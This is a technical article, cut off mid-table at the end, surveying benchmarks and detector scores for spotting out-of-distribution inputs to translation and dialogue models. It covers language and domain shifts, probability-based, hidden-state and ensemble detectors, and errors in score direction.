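# Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in translation and dialogue models: language shifts, domain shifts, metrics and fair comparison

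## What does it mean for an input to be out of distribution for a translation or dialogue model?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of spotting inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. For a translation model, such an input might be a sentence in the wrong language, or a drug leaflet when the model learned from everyday sentences. For a chatbot that books hotels, it might be office gossip. The model still produces an answer, because its basic design gives it no way to decline, and the answer may be nonsense. A detector gives each input a score meant to separate OOD inputs from normal ones, so that the system can hold back its answer or send the input to a person. To test detectors, researchers build benchmarks from a corpus that represents normal input (the in-distribution, or IN, corpus) and a second that differs from it in some chosen way (the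 OOD corpus). A good detector gives the OOD corpus higher scores.

Much of the work on detectors was done for classifiers, which choose one label from a short fixed list. Translation and dialogue models write text, and *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detector for summarisation and translation, argues that they therefore need their own methods.

### How the models write

The usual translation model has two halves. The encoder reads the source sentence, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and turns each token into a vector of numbers. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it takes the encoder's vectors together with the tokens written so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The system picks a token, appends it, and repeats until it picks the token that marks the end. If $x$ is the source and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the output,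 the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, explain why the models work this way. With a vocabulary of $K$ tokens there are $K^L$ possible outputs of length $L$, far too many to score one by one, whereas a distribution over $K$ tokens is manageable.

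A dialogue model works the same way, with the conversation so far as $x$ and the next reply as $y$. Some dialogue models use a single network to process $x$ and generate $y$, but they also produce one distribution per token.

Each step is therefore a classification problem, with the vocabulary as the labels. But the steps are not independent, because a bad token becomes part of the context for every later one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* that this makes unfamiliar input more dangerous for generators than for classifiers. They often saw a summariser trained on BBC articles output "All images are copyrighted" when given CNN articles.

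### Score, threshold, decision

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, state the detection task formally. Their paper also introduces LOFTER, a benchmark for translation and dialogue models. A detector is a function $a(x)$, the anomaly score, which assigns each input a non-negative number; higher means more likely OOD. Someone fixes a threshold $\gamma$, and the decision is

$$g(x, \gamma) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{flag as OOD}) & \text{if } a(x) > \gamma \\ 0 \ (\text{accept as IN}) & \text{if } a(x) \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

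In deployment nobody has a sample of the odd inputs still to come, so Darrin and colleagues set $\gamma$ from ordinary data alone, at a level that lets at least 80% of IN inputs through. That can mean turning away up to a fifth of normal traffic. (Some papers score normality instead and flag an input when its score falls below the threshold. Reversing the sign makes the two conventions agree.)

Suppose a user sends Catalan to a model that translates Spanish into English. The languages are closely related, and the user may not notice the mistake. Darrin and colleagues tested this case and published some of the results, with a BLEU score for each. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many word sequences an output shares with a human reference translation.

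| Catalan input | Reference translation | Model output | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahir a la nit vàrem treballar fins a les deu. | Last night we worked until 10 p.m. | the input, copied unchanged | 3.75 |
| Aquell que menteix, robarà. | He that will lie, will steal. | right in outline, but the liar has become "mindless" | 12.22 |
| Austràlia no és Àustria. | Australia isn't Austria. | Austràlia is not Austria. | 21.86 |
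| Açò és un peix. | This is a fish. | a long run of the letter "a" | 0.00 |

One of their detectors gives the sentence about working until ten a score of 1.23 and the one about Australia a score of 0.82. Any threshold between those values flags the first and accepts the second. A user would be happy with that outcome, but the benchmark counts it as one hit and one miss because both sentences are Catalan.

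### Kinds of shift

In the broadest sense, a distribution shift occurs when the test data come from a different probability distribution than the training data. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on the subject, gives this definition but calls it too broad to be useful. Even last year's news and this year's news differ in this sense, so benchmark designers choose particular kinds of difference to test.

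In a language shift, the input is in a language the model was not built to process. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) treat this as the extreme case in *Wat zei je?*, where they gave Dutch sentences to a German-English translation model. In a domain shift, the input is in the expected language, but its subject, genre or style differs from the training data, as when a model trained on news commentary receives parliamentary speeches, or one trained on newspaper prose receives Reddit comments.

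Shifts also differ in size. In a near shift, the inputs closely resemble the IN corpus, while in a far shift they plainly differ from it. For their BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues classified news from other publishers as near, and chat transcripts and Reddit stories as far. They supported this split by counting shared word sequences. They did not make this distinction for translation, where the inputs are single sentences and the corpora vary less.

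The labels "near" and "far" describe how similar two texts look, which poorly predicts how badly the model will do. Most of LOFTER's language shifts pair closely related languages such as Spanish and Catalan, yet average BLEU across the language shifts falls from 60.5 on in-distribution inputs to 18.3 on out-of-distribution inputs. Across the domain shifts, it falls only from 46.9 to 43.3.

### Semantic and background shift

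Another way to sort shifts comes from text classification. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, split an input's features into semantic features $\phi_s(x)$, which depend on the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b(x)$, which are independent of it, so that $p(\phi_b(x) \mid y) = p(\phi_b(x))$. In a film review, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic because they bear on whether the review is positive, while "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is therefore a background shift. A semantic shift happens when new classes appear, as when someone asks a flight-booking system for meal vouchers.

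The split predicts which detectors will fail. A classifier's confidence comes from $p(y \mid x)$, which is proportional to $p(\phi_b(x) \mid y)\, p(\phi_s(x) \mid y)\, p(y)$. The background term is the same for every label, so it drops out, and confidence should barely change under a background shift. Arora and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier fine-tuned on film reviews and then given Yelp reviews of businesses. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random IN input (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Classifier confidence reached only 0.575, while a language model that scored how probable the text was reached 0.987. On news topics the classifier had never seen, confidence did better than the language model, with 0.789 against 0.602.

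This scheme is useful for classifiers, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) builds on it. Its formal definition of OOD detection covers only semantic shift. The training data have classes 1 to $K$, and everything new at test time goes into class $K+1$.

A translation model has no class $K+1$, because its labels at each step are vocabulary tokens and the vocabulary is the same whatever the input. Treating the whole target sentence as the label doesn't help, because almost nothing in the source is then independent of the label, so nearly every feature counts as semantic. For example, "movie" is a background feature for a sentiment classifier, but a translation model has to translate it and also preserve the sentence's formality.

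A Catalan sentence and its Spanish counterpart can share the same correct English translation, so giving Catalan to a Spanish-English model need not change the distribution of correct outputs. By Arora and colleagues' reasoning, this seems to be a background shift. Their sentiment classifiers never lost more than ten points of accuracy under background shift, but the Spanish-English model mostly fails on Catalan. Dialogue raises a similar problem. The request for meal vouchers is a new class for a system that sorts requests into intents, but a model that only writes replies has no list of intents. "Language shift" and "domain shift" are less precise terms, but they describe where the text came from and need no labels.

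### Quality estimation and hallucination detection

Quality estimation, which predicts how good a translation is without a reference translation, is easy to confuse with OOD detection. According to Xiao and colleagues, a quality estimator is usually a second model trained on examples of machine output and human corrections, and its test sentences usually come from the same domain as its training data. Their own detector needs only the parallel corpus that trained the translation model, and is meant to find OOD input. They add that a system's confidence in its output need not agree with human judgement of that output. The two tasks overlap loosely, since OOD input often leads to bad translations. On LOFTER's language shifts, the quality estimator COMET-QE reached an AUROC of 0.71 as an OOD detector, against 0.95 for the best detector Darrin and colleagues tried.

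Hallucination detection looks for one kind of failure, translations whose content is detached from the source. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (2022) distinguishes fluent output that has little or nothing to do with the source from oscillatory output, which keeps repeating itself. Unfamiliar input can cause both. One of Xiao and colleagues' Dutch sentences, about debtor countries regaining their competitiveness, produced English containing "rivalrivalrivalrival" and several similar loops. But Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, produced both types through particular patterns of noise in the training corpus, without altering the source sentence. A hallucination therefore doesn't prove that the input was unfamiliar. Hallucination detection and out-of-distribution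 detection look more alike in the literature than they are, partly because, as *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022) points out, earlier studies often provoked hallucinations by perturbing the data or testing under domain shift.

"Austràlia no és Àustria" pulls the three tasks apart. It is Catalan, so an OOD detector ought to flag it. The output, "Austràlia is not Austria", is right except for one untranslated name, so a quality estimator ought to rate it fairly well and a hallucination detector ought to find nothing. (Its BLEU of 21.86 is a reminder that BLEU punishes "is not" where the reference has "isn't".)

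Many detectors use uncertainty as a stand-in for unfamiliarity, which adds to the confusion. Xiao and colleagues translate a sentence several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and measure how much the translations disagree. The disagreement was 0 for a plain German sentence about a pilot project in Nevada and 8617 for the Dutch sentence about debtor countries. It was 3122 for an ordinary German sentence saying that vegan dishes are for everyone, although nearly all the sampled translations were fine and differed mainly in choices such as "basically" or "essentially". Malinin and Gales separate data uncertainty, which belongs to the task, from knowledge uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of understanding of the data. They class disagreement scores like this one as measures of knowledge uncertainty, but the vegan example suggests that comparing wordings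 also picks up harmless variation in phrasing.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that detectors built on supervised models wrongly equate high uncertainty, or a large distance between internal features, with being OOD, and that better engineering cannot remove the resulting errors. Translation seems, if anything, more prone to the first mistake than classification, because a sentence can have many good translations. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) adapt OOD scores to detect hallucinations in reasoning tasks and report strong accuracy. OOD scores can evidently be useful for other tasks, which is a reason to be clear about which label a benchmark uses.

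### Why the corpus supplies the label

Nobody can tell by reading a sentence whether it belongs to a model's training distribution. The distribution is known only through a finite sample, and a translation model doesn't estimate it, because the model computes the probability of an output given a source, not the probability of the source. Benchmarks therefore use corpus membership as the label. Every sentence from the OOD corpus counts as positive and every sentence from the IN corpus as negative. These labels require no manual annotation, and anyone can reproduce them.

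The assumption is that everything in the OOD corpus is unfamiliar to the model and everything in the IN corpus is familiar. Either part can be wrong, because medical leaflets contain plain sentences that could appear anywhere, and even carefully prepared datasets may contain a significant share of outliers. Darrin and colleagues accept this second problem, which is one reason they let their threshold reject some IN data. The assumption is safest when the model is narrow and its training data are public. Darrin and colleagues therefore chose translation models for single language pairs, as it is hard to say which languages are unfamiliar to a multilingual model.

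Whether an input is OOD is a separate question from how well the model handles it. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) say explicitly in *Shifts* that a model may handle some shifted inputs well and may do poorly on rare inputs that match its training data. Ren and colleagues found an example of shifted text that the model handled well, a corpus of legal text that it translated better than most of the other corpora and that their detectors could not tell from the training domain.

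The main designs, by date:

- 2020: Xiao and colleagues mix German news with Dutch for a German-English model, and separately test a model that learned only from news commentary on European Parliament proceedings.
- 2020: Malinin and Gales give an English-German system transcripts of spoken English, English sentences with their tokens shuffled, and sentences in French and German.
- 2021: Malinin and colleagues set news against Reddit comments for English-Russian translation, and score translation quality and uncertainty together.
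- 2022: Ren and colleagues test an English-French model on news discussions, Reddit comments and five specialised domains, alongside a summarisation benchmark with near and far shifts.
- 2022: LOFTER, by Darrin and colleagues, combines language shifts between mostly related languages, domain shifts away from everyday sentences, and shifts between dialogue corpora.

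## What do the detectors measure, and what must they be given?

Most detectors use quantities that a translation or dialogue model already computes, namely the token probabilities at each step and the internal vectors, called hidden states, that lead to them. A detector may use the probabilities alone, compare the probabilities or hidden states with those stored from normal inputs, or run the model several times and measure how much the outputs vary. Each method relies on a different assumption about how unfamiliar input affects a model, and each requires different access.

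"Black-box", the usual word for limited access to a model, has two meanings here. Darrin and colleagues call their setting black-box because their detectors use the output probabilities and not the hidden states. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for methods that need only the generated text, and so lists the same detectors as white-box. The stricter meaning is the relevant one for a commercial service that returns only text.

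### Scores from the output probabilities

Let $p_t(i)$ be the probability of token $i$ at step $t$, $K$ the size of the vocabulary and $T$ the number of tokens in the output. The simplest score is the average negative log-probability of the tokens the system chose:

$$a_L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Papers call this the length-normalised likelihood score. Its exponential is the perplexity, which ranks inputs identically.

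Dividing by $T$ can change which output looks more suspicious. Suppose a model gives each token of a forty-token translation a probability of 0.9, and each token of a three-token translation a probability of 0.4. Without the division the scores are 4.2 and 2.7, so the longer translation looks more suspicious. With it they are 0.11 and 0.92, so the shorter one does. The RAINPROOF paper prints the formula with the division in its main text and without it in its appendix. Xiao and colleagues use a compromise called the beam score, which divides the log-probability by $((5+T)/6)^{0.6}$. For forty tokens the divisor is only about 3.35, so the score still penalizes long outputs.

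Average maximum softmax probability, or MSP, takes the largest probability at each step:

$$a_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i\, p_t(i)$$

If the system always picks the most probable token, this score and the likelihood use the same numbers. The likelihood averages their logarithms, which makes it more sensitive to a single improbable token. Neither uses the rest of the distribution. For example, the MSP is 0.5 both when a step splits its probability evenly between two words and when it gives one word 0.5 and spreads the rest over thousands.

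The energy score uses the logits $f_t(i)$, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities:

$$a_E(x) = -\frac{\tau}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_t(i)/\tau}$$

A large temperature $\tau$ flattens the distribution. The assumption is that familiar input produces larger logits and therefore lower energy. The probabilities don't determine the energy, although papers usually group it with the probability-based scores. Adding 5 to every logit lowers the energy by 5 but leaves every probability unchanged. This detector therefore can't be used with a service that returns probabilities without logits.

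RAINPROOF's no-reference detectors use the whole distribution. They measure how far each step is from the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token probability $1/K$, and average over the steps:

$$a_{\mathcal I}(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal I(p_t \,\|\, u)$$

For the measure $\mathcal I$, Darrin and colleagues use either the Rényi divergence or the Fisher-Rao distance:

$$D_\alpha(p\|q) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\log\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{q_i^{\alpha-1}}, \qquad \mathrm{FR}(p\|q) = \frac{2}{\pi}\arccos\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

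The Rényi divergence and the Fisher-Rao distance are both zero when the two distributions are equal. Smaller values of the Rényi parameter $\alpha$ give improbable tokens more weight. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over $K$ tokens equals $\log K$ minus the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the Rényi and Fisher-Rao scores both depend only on the sum of $\sqrt{p_i q_i}$, so they rank single distributions identically and can disagree only after averaging over steps.

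All these scores take little time to compute. Darrin and colleagues report about 2 milliseconds per input for the Rényi score and 0.1 for MSP. The scores share a weakness, because they measure confidence and a model can be confident on unfamiliar text. Ren and colleagues found that their BBC summariser had lower perplexity on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC ones. A model may also be confident in loops such as the long run of the letter "a", since each repetition can make the next one easier to predict.

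### Which way does the score point?

RAINPROOF's rule of flagging high scores works only if the score has the right sign, which a small example can check. Take a vocabulary of three words. At one step the model is nearly certain and outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), and at another it is close to guessing and outputs (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Their entropies are 0.394 and 1.089, and $\log 3$ is 1.099, so the KL divergences from uniform are about 0.70 and 0.01. The other scores follow from the formulas above, assuming that the system picks the first word:

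| Score as printed | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Output with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.11 | 0.92 | the near-guess |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.40 | the confident one |
| KL divergence from uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 | the confident one |
| Rényi divergence, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.005 | the confident one |
| Fisher-Rao distance | 0.40 | 0.04 | the confident one |

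Taken literally, RAINPROOF's rule flags the confident output first. The paper's wording leaves the intended direction unclear, because it describes the score as a measure of normality in the introduction and as the model's average uncertainty in the method section. The appendix also defines AUROC as the probability that an IN input scores higher than an OOD one, the reverse of the usual definition.

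Darrin and colleagues released their code in a library called ToddBenchmark. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg*, part of the software behind Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, contains an adaptation of that library's scoring code. It computes the divergence, shifted by a constant, and returns it without reversing the sign. With the default settings ($\alpha = 0.5$, temperature 2), the confident distribution above scores −2.07 and the near-guess scores −2.20, but the comment in the code describes higher values as more uncertain, which is backwards. The "neg" in the file's name presumably stands for negentropy, another name for divergence from uniform, and not for a minus sign. LM-Polygraph's *lm_polygraph.estimators.fisher_rao module* also presents distance from uniform as an estimate of uncertainty.

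The adaptation can't prove which sign produced the published results, because an evaluation script may reverse a score before computing anything. The published correlations with translation quality suggest that a script did so. On ordinary inputs, the Rényi score correlates with BLEU at −0.27, so higher scores accompany worse translations. The likelihood score correlates at +0.28, which Darrin and colleagues read as likelier outputs being better, although this reverses the sign of their printed formula for that score. If the Rényi score also measured confidence, we would expect both correlations to have the same sign. The simplest explanation is that the experiments used the Rényi score with its sign reversed, which would make the formula in the paper wrong but leave the results valid.

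A wrong sign may already have affected later work. Vashurin and colleagues define both RAINPROOF scores as uncertainty without reversing them, then measure how well each score identifies poor outputs, on a scale where random choice gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On translation with Stable LM 2, both scores got about −0.18. A wrong sign is an obvious possible explanation, but it can't fully explain the results. Across all their tasks, the Rényi score got −0.54 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters and +0.21 on outputs of 86 to 138 characters, and reversing it would make the second result worse.

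The same library implements a closely related score correctly. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.self_certainty* computes the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so that the uniform distribution comes first, and then negates the result. The confident distribution scores −0.93 and the nearly uniform one scores −0.01, consistent with the stated meaning that higher is more uncertain.

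A benchmark should publish the direction of every score, because it is easy to miss that a score is being read the wrong way round. Reversing a score turns an AUROC of 0.95 into 0.05, which looks suspicious, but in deployment there may be no visible sign. A threshold set to accept 80% of IN inputs will still accept 80% of them, but the system will reject the inputs that the detector rates most likely to be IN. A user can't safely fix the direction by trying both and keeping the better AUROC, since that uses OOD examples that a detector isn't supposed to have. A short statement in the documentation is enough. PyTorch-OOD's *General Information*, which documents a general library of detectors, states that for all methods higher scores mean greater certainty that an input is OOD.

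### Comparing probabilities with a reference set

The uniform distribution is an arbitrary point of comparison, as Darrin and colleagues acknowledge. Their second version of RAINPROOF replaces it with a reference set $\mathcal R$, a sample of IN inputs. The system first runs the model on every reference input and stores the average of its step distributions:

$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

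It computes the same average for each new input, and then searches the reference set for the closest match:

$$a^{*}_{\mathcal I}(x) = \min_{r \in \mathcal R}\; \mathcal I\big(\bar p(r)\,\|\,\bar p(x)\big)$$

This is called an information projection, by analogy with projecting a point onto the nearest part of a surface. A large score means that nothing in the reference set resembles the new input, so here the direction of the score, as printed, agrees with the rule for flagging inputs.

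Averaging first keeps storage manageable but changes what the detector measures. For example, a two-token output with the confident steps (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) has the average (0.475, 0.475, 0.05). An output with probabilities of (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) at both steps has the same average, even though the model was uncertain between the first two words each time. The projection therefore reflects which words received probability over the whole output, and carries little information about how confident the model was at each step.

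The nearest reference can also help a person understand a decision. For the Catalan sentence about working until ten, the closest reference was "Dar gato por liebre", a Spanish idiom about passing off a cat as a hare. "Austràlia no és Àustria" had a lower score, and its closest reference was "La vida no es fácil" (life is not easy), which has the same "no es" construction. Darrin and colleagues say that the model generally handles an input better when the match is close in meaning. Their examples support a weaker claim, because a Catalan sentence calling a letter very strange scored lower still, at 0.74, although its match, "Este carro es chiquito" (this car is small), resembles it only in grammar.

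The search takes about 90 milliseconds per input, compared with 2 for the version without references. Using more than about 1,200 references made little difference on dialogue shifts. But each stored average contains one number per vocabulary token, so with a 50,000-token vocabulary, 1,200 references require 60 million numbers.

### Distances between hidden states

Other detectors measure familiarity inside the network. Ren and colleagues average the vectors from the encoder's final layer, one per input token, to get a single vector $z$ for the sentence. They fit a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the vectors of training sentences. It has a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely the vectors spread in each direction and how their components vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new sentence is

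$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The inverse covariance puts every direction on a common scale. If the training vectors have variance 4 along one axis and 0.25 along another, a step of 2 from the mean counts as $4/4 = 1$ along the first and $4/0.25 = 16$ along the second. Ren and colleagues also compute a version from the decoder's vectors, fitted to the correct outputs in the training data. Darrin and colleagues use the encoder and write the score as $1/(1+\mathrm{MD})$. This score is largest for the most normal inputs, so its direction also conflicts with their rule.

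Estimating the covariance matrix takes a fair amount of data. Ren and colleagues' translation model has vectors of 512 numbers, so $\Sigma$ has 131,328 distinct entries, which they estimated from 100,000 sentence pairs. Vashurin and colleagues set aside only 1,000 training examples for detectors of this type. If there are no more examples than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse and the formula cannot be computed.

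The main objection to the Mahalanobis distance is that one Gaussian describes only a single cloud of points, densest at the centre. A classifier's data often form several clouds, but these roughly match the classes, so the usual remedy is to fit one Gaussian per class. Text generators have no comparable classes. Darrin and colleagues argue that a generator would need one Gaussian per token, or per some other grouping that nobody has identified.

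A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose half the training sentences cluster around −3 and half around +3, each cluster with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 9.25. A training sentence at the centre of either cluster gets a distance of $9/9.25$, or about 0.97. An input at 0, in the empty gap between the clusters, gets a distance of 0, so it looks more normal than almost every training sentence.

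Darrin and colleagues' evidence is a pair of plots of encoder vectors, reduced to two dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest spread. The plots show several clumps, with a cross marking the fitted mean. Clumps within the IN data would be good evidence against a Gaussian fit, because any linear projection of a Gaussian is also Gaussian. However, the plots show German and Spanish text on a French model, a combination missing from the paper's list of LOFTER shifts, and they don't show how many detection errors the poor fit causes. The distance did well enough in the benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.92 on language shifts. An OOD corpus may lie far outside all the clumps, in which case the gaps between them do little harm.

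Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, replace the Gaussian with a measure called data depth. They average a text's vectors over all hidden layers, project the result and the reference vectors onto lines, and check where the new vector ranks among the others. A text that falls near the edge on most lines has low depth and is probably OOD. They developed the method for classifiers. Ranking doesn't require a bell curve, but it doesn't solve the problem of the gap. An input at 0 in the example above has half the training sentences on each side, so it gets the highest possible depth.

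Averaging the token vectors loses information too. Two opposite vectors have the same average as two zero vectors. *AP-OOD* replaces the average with attention pooling, which uses the individual token vectors. It can work with IN data alone or with a limited number of example outliers added. Without outliers, it modestly lowered the false-positive rate at 95% recall on English-French translation, from 77.08% to 70.37%.

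### Adding a background corpus

A sentence may be far from the training data for reasons that have little to do with its domain, and a plain distance can't tell the difference. Ren and colleagues' answer is to fit a second Gaussian to a large, mixed corpus and subtract its distance:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z)$$

Here $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance from the background Gaussian. A positive relative Mahalanobis distance means that the sentence fits the background better than the training domain, and a negative one means the opposite. For translation, the background was 100,000 sentence pairs from ParaCrawl, a corpus of web text. Another web corpus, split into sentences, worked about equally well.

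For the decoder's version, Ren and colleagues fit the background Gaussian to the model's own outputs on background text, while the IN Gaussian still uses correct translations. This removes the need for translated background data. The outputs also contain the kinds of defect the model produces on unfamiliar input, which increases the contrast between the two Gaussians. The model must be run once over the whole background sample.

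Subtracting the background distance doesn't fix the problem with fitting a single Gaussian. If the background in the earlier example has mean 0 and variance 100, the input in the gap still scores 0, while training sentences at the cluster centres score about 0.88.

With a background corpus available, one can also train an ordinary classifier to separate the two sets. Ren and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the hidden-state vectors and use its logit for the background class, $w^{\top}z + b$, as the score. The two methods are related. If both Gaussians share a covariance matrix, the squared terms cancel in the subtraction:

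$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = 2(\mu_0-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z + \text{constant}$$

This is linear in $z$, like the logit. In that special case, both detectors measure which of the two corpora an input resembles more, so a sentence that resembles neither can be classed with either. With separate covariances, the relative distance is more flexible. In Ren and colleagues' summarisation tests, its scores for near shifts fell between those for normal text and far shifts, whereas the classifier's scores for near and far shifts largely overlapped.

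### Running the model more than once

Many different settings of a network's weights would fit the training data equally well. The detectors in this group assume that these settings will agree on familiar sentences and disagree on unfamiliar ones.

Xiao and colleagues get varied networks from a single model through dropout, the random switching-off of its parts. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, but here it stays on while the model translates. Each of $N$ runs gives a translation $y_i$, and the score, called BLEU variance, adds up the disagreement over all pairs:

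$$\mathrm{BLEUVar}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\mathrm{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\big)^2$$

BLEU runs from 0 to 1 in this formula, which counts each pair twice because BLEU changes slightly when the two texts swap roles. Unlike the other detectors, this one also changes the translation the user receives, since the system returns the sample most similar to the rest. A simpler variant keeps the ordinary translation, calculates its probability under each of the $N$ networks, and takes the logarithm of the average.

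Malinin and Gales compare probabilities instead of finished texts, using an ensemble of $M$ models. If $P_m$ is the distribution over outputs from model $m$, and $\bar P$ is the average of these distributions, one measure of disagreement is the mutual information:

$$\mathcal I = \mathcal H[\bar P] - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal H[P_m]$$

where $\mathcal H$ is the entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty and the second is the data uncertainty, so the difference is the knowledge uncertainty. The three-word vocabulary shows the benefit. If two models both output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the total uncertainty is 1.09 and the mutual information is 0, because the models agree that several words would do. If one outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the other (0.05, 0.9, 0.05), the total uncertainty is lower, at 0.86, but the mutual information is 0.46. Each model is confident, and they contradict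 each other. A score based on one model's confidence would find the second case reassuring.

For whole sentences the formula is impossible to compute exactly, because it sums over every possible output. An estimate from samples requires separate samples from each model. Malinin and Gales therefore introduce the reverse mutual information:

$$\mathcal M = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(\bar P \,\|\, P_m)$$

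This averages over outputs from $\bar P$, which the ensemble generates anyway when it translates. The search for a good translation leaves a list of candidates $y^{(b)}$ with lengths $L_b$, and the estimate reuses them:

$$\mathcal M \approx \sum_{b}\frac{\pi_b}{L_b}\cdot\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{\bar P(y^{(b)}\mid x)}{P_m(y^{(b)}\mid x)}$$

The weights $\pi_b$ sum to 1 and are larger for more probable candidates. In the two-model example, the reverse mutual information is 0.77. The estimate takes extra computation unless the user already runs an ensemble, which means running $M$ networks on every input.

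Where dropout and ensembles are out of reach, one can ask the same model for several random outputs. Semantic entropy, one of the methods in Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark, groups the outputs by meaning before measuring their spread. That should help with harmless variation in wording, as in the translations of the vegan sentence. A text-only method in the same benchmark is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of outputs:

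$$U_{\text{Deg}}(x) = 1 - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s(y_i, y_j)$$

where $s$ may be word overlap or another model's judgement of whether one text implies the other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) combines this kind of consistency with the model's own confidence. These methods aim to find poor outputs, and Vashurin and colleagues and the minimum-Bayes-risk paper both tested them on French-English and German-English translation without a separate OOD corpus. How well they detect shifted input is therefore a separate question.

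### What each detector requires

The table counts only what a detector needs by design. For the likelihood detector in LOFTER, Darrin and colleagues also tuned the translation model further on development data, which the table does not count. Detectors also differ in how much access to probabilities they need. The likelihood and MSP need one number per step, which a service might provide, while RAINPROOF needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary. "Extra runs" means additional work for each new input and excludes the one-off work of preparing a reference set.

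| Detector | Output probabilities | Hidden states | IN data | Background data | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised likelihood | chosen token | no | no | no | no |
| Average MSP | top token | no | no | no | no |
| Average energy | all logits | no | no | no | no |
| Rényi or Fisher-Rao against uniform | all tokens | no | no | no | no |
| Self-certainty | all tokens | no | no | no | no |
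| Information projection | all tokens | no | yes | no | no |
| Mahalanobis distance | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Data depth | no | all layers | yes | no | no |
| *AP-OOD* | no | one vector per token | yes | optional outliers | no |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Binary classifier | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| BLEU variance | no | no | no | no | yes, with dropout on |
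| Ensemble disagreement | from every model | no | no | no | yes, one per model |
| Semantic entropy | of sampled outputs | no | no | no | yes |
| Average similarity of outputs | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Minimum-Bayes-risk uncertainty | yes | no | no | no | yes |

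## How is a language shift built, and does it work for multilingual models?

A language shift is easy to build. The designer chooses a translation model for one source language, uses a test set in that language as the IN corpus, and feeds the model a test set in another language. If both sets have English translations, BLEU measures how much the change of language lowers translation quality.

Whether a text counts as foreign depends on the model. LOFTER draws most of its language-shift sentences from Tatoeba, a volunteer-built collection of short everyday sentences with translations. The Dutch set serves as the out-of-distribution corpus for a German-English model and, apparently, as the in-distribution corpus for a Dutch-English one.

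### Dutch sentences for a German model

Xiao and colleagues trained a German-English model on 4.6 million sentence pairs of news commentary, parliamentary proceedings and web text. It scored 33 BLEU on a test set of about 3,000 German news sentences. They then gave it 3,000 Dutch sentences from a news commentary corpus. Dutch shares much of its vocabulary with German, so the sentences look plausible to someone who speaks neither language natively. The two sets differ slightly in genre, but the training data include German news commentary, so most of the difference should come from the language.

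Their histograms of BLEU variance, the disagreement between repeated translations, show two distinct clusters, one per language. They don't report an AUROC, but they sorted all 6,000 sentences by BLEU variance. The half with lower variance had nearly the same translation quality as the German set alone, so it must have been mostly German.

They also averaged the score by output length. With ten samples the maximum is 9,000.

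| Output length | German input | Dutch input |
|---|---|---|
| 1-10 | 2,580 | 4,772 |
| 11-20 | 1,867 | 5,388 |
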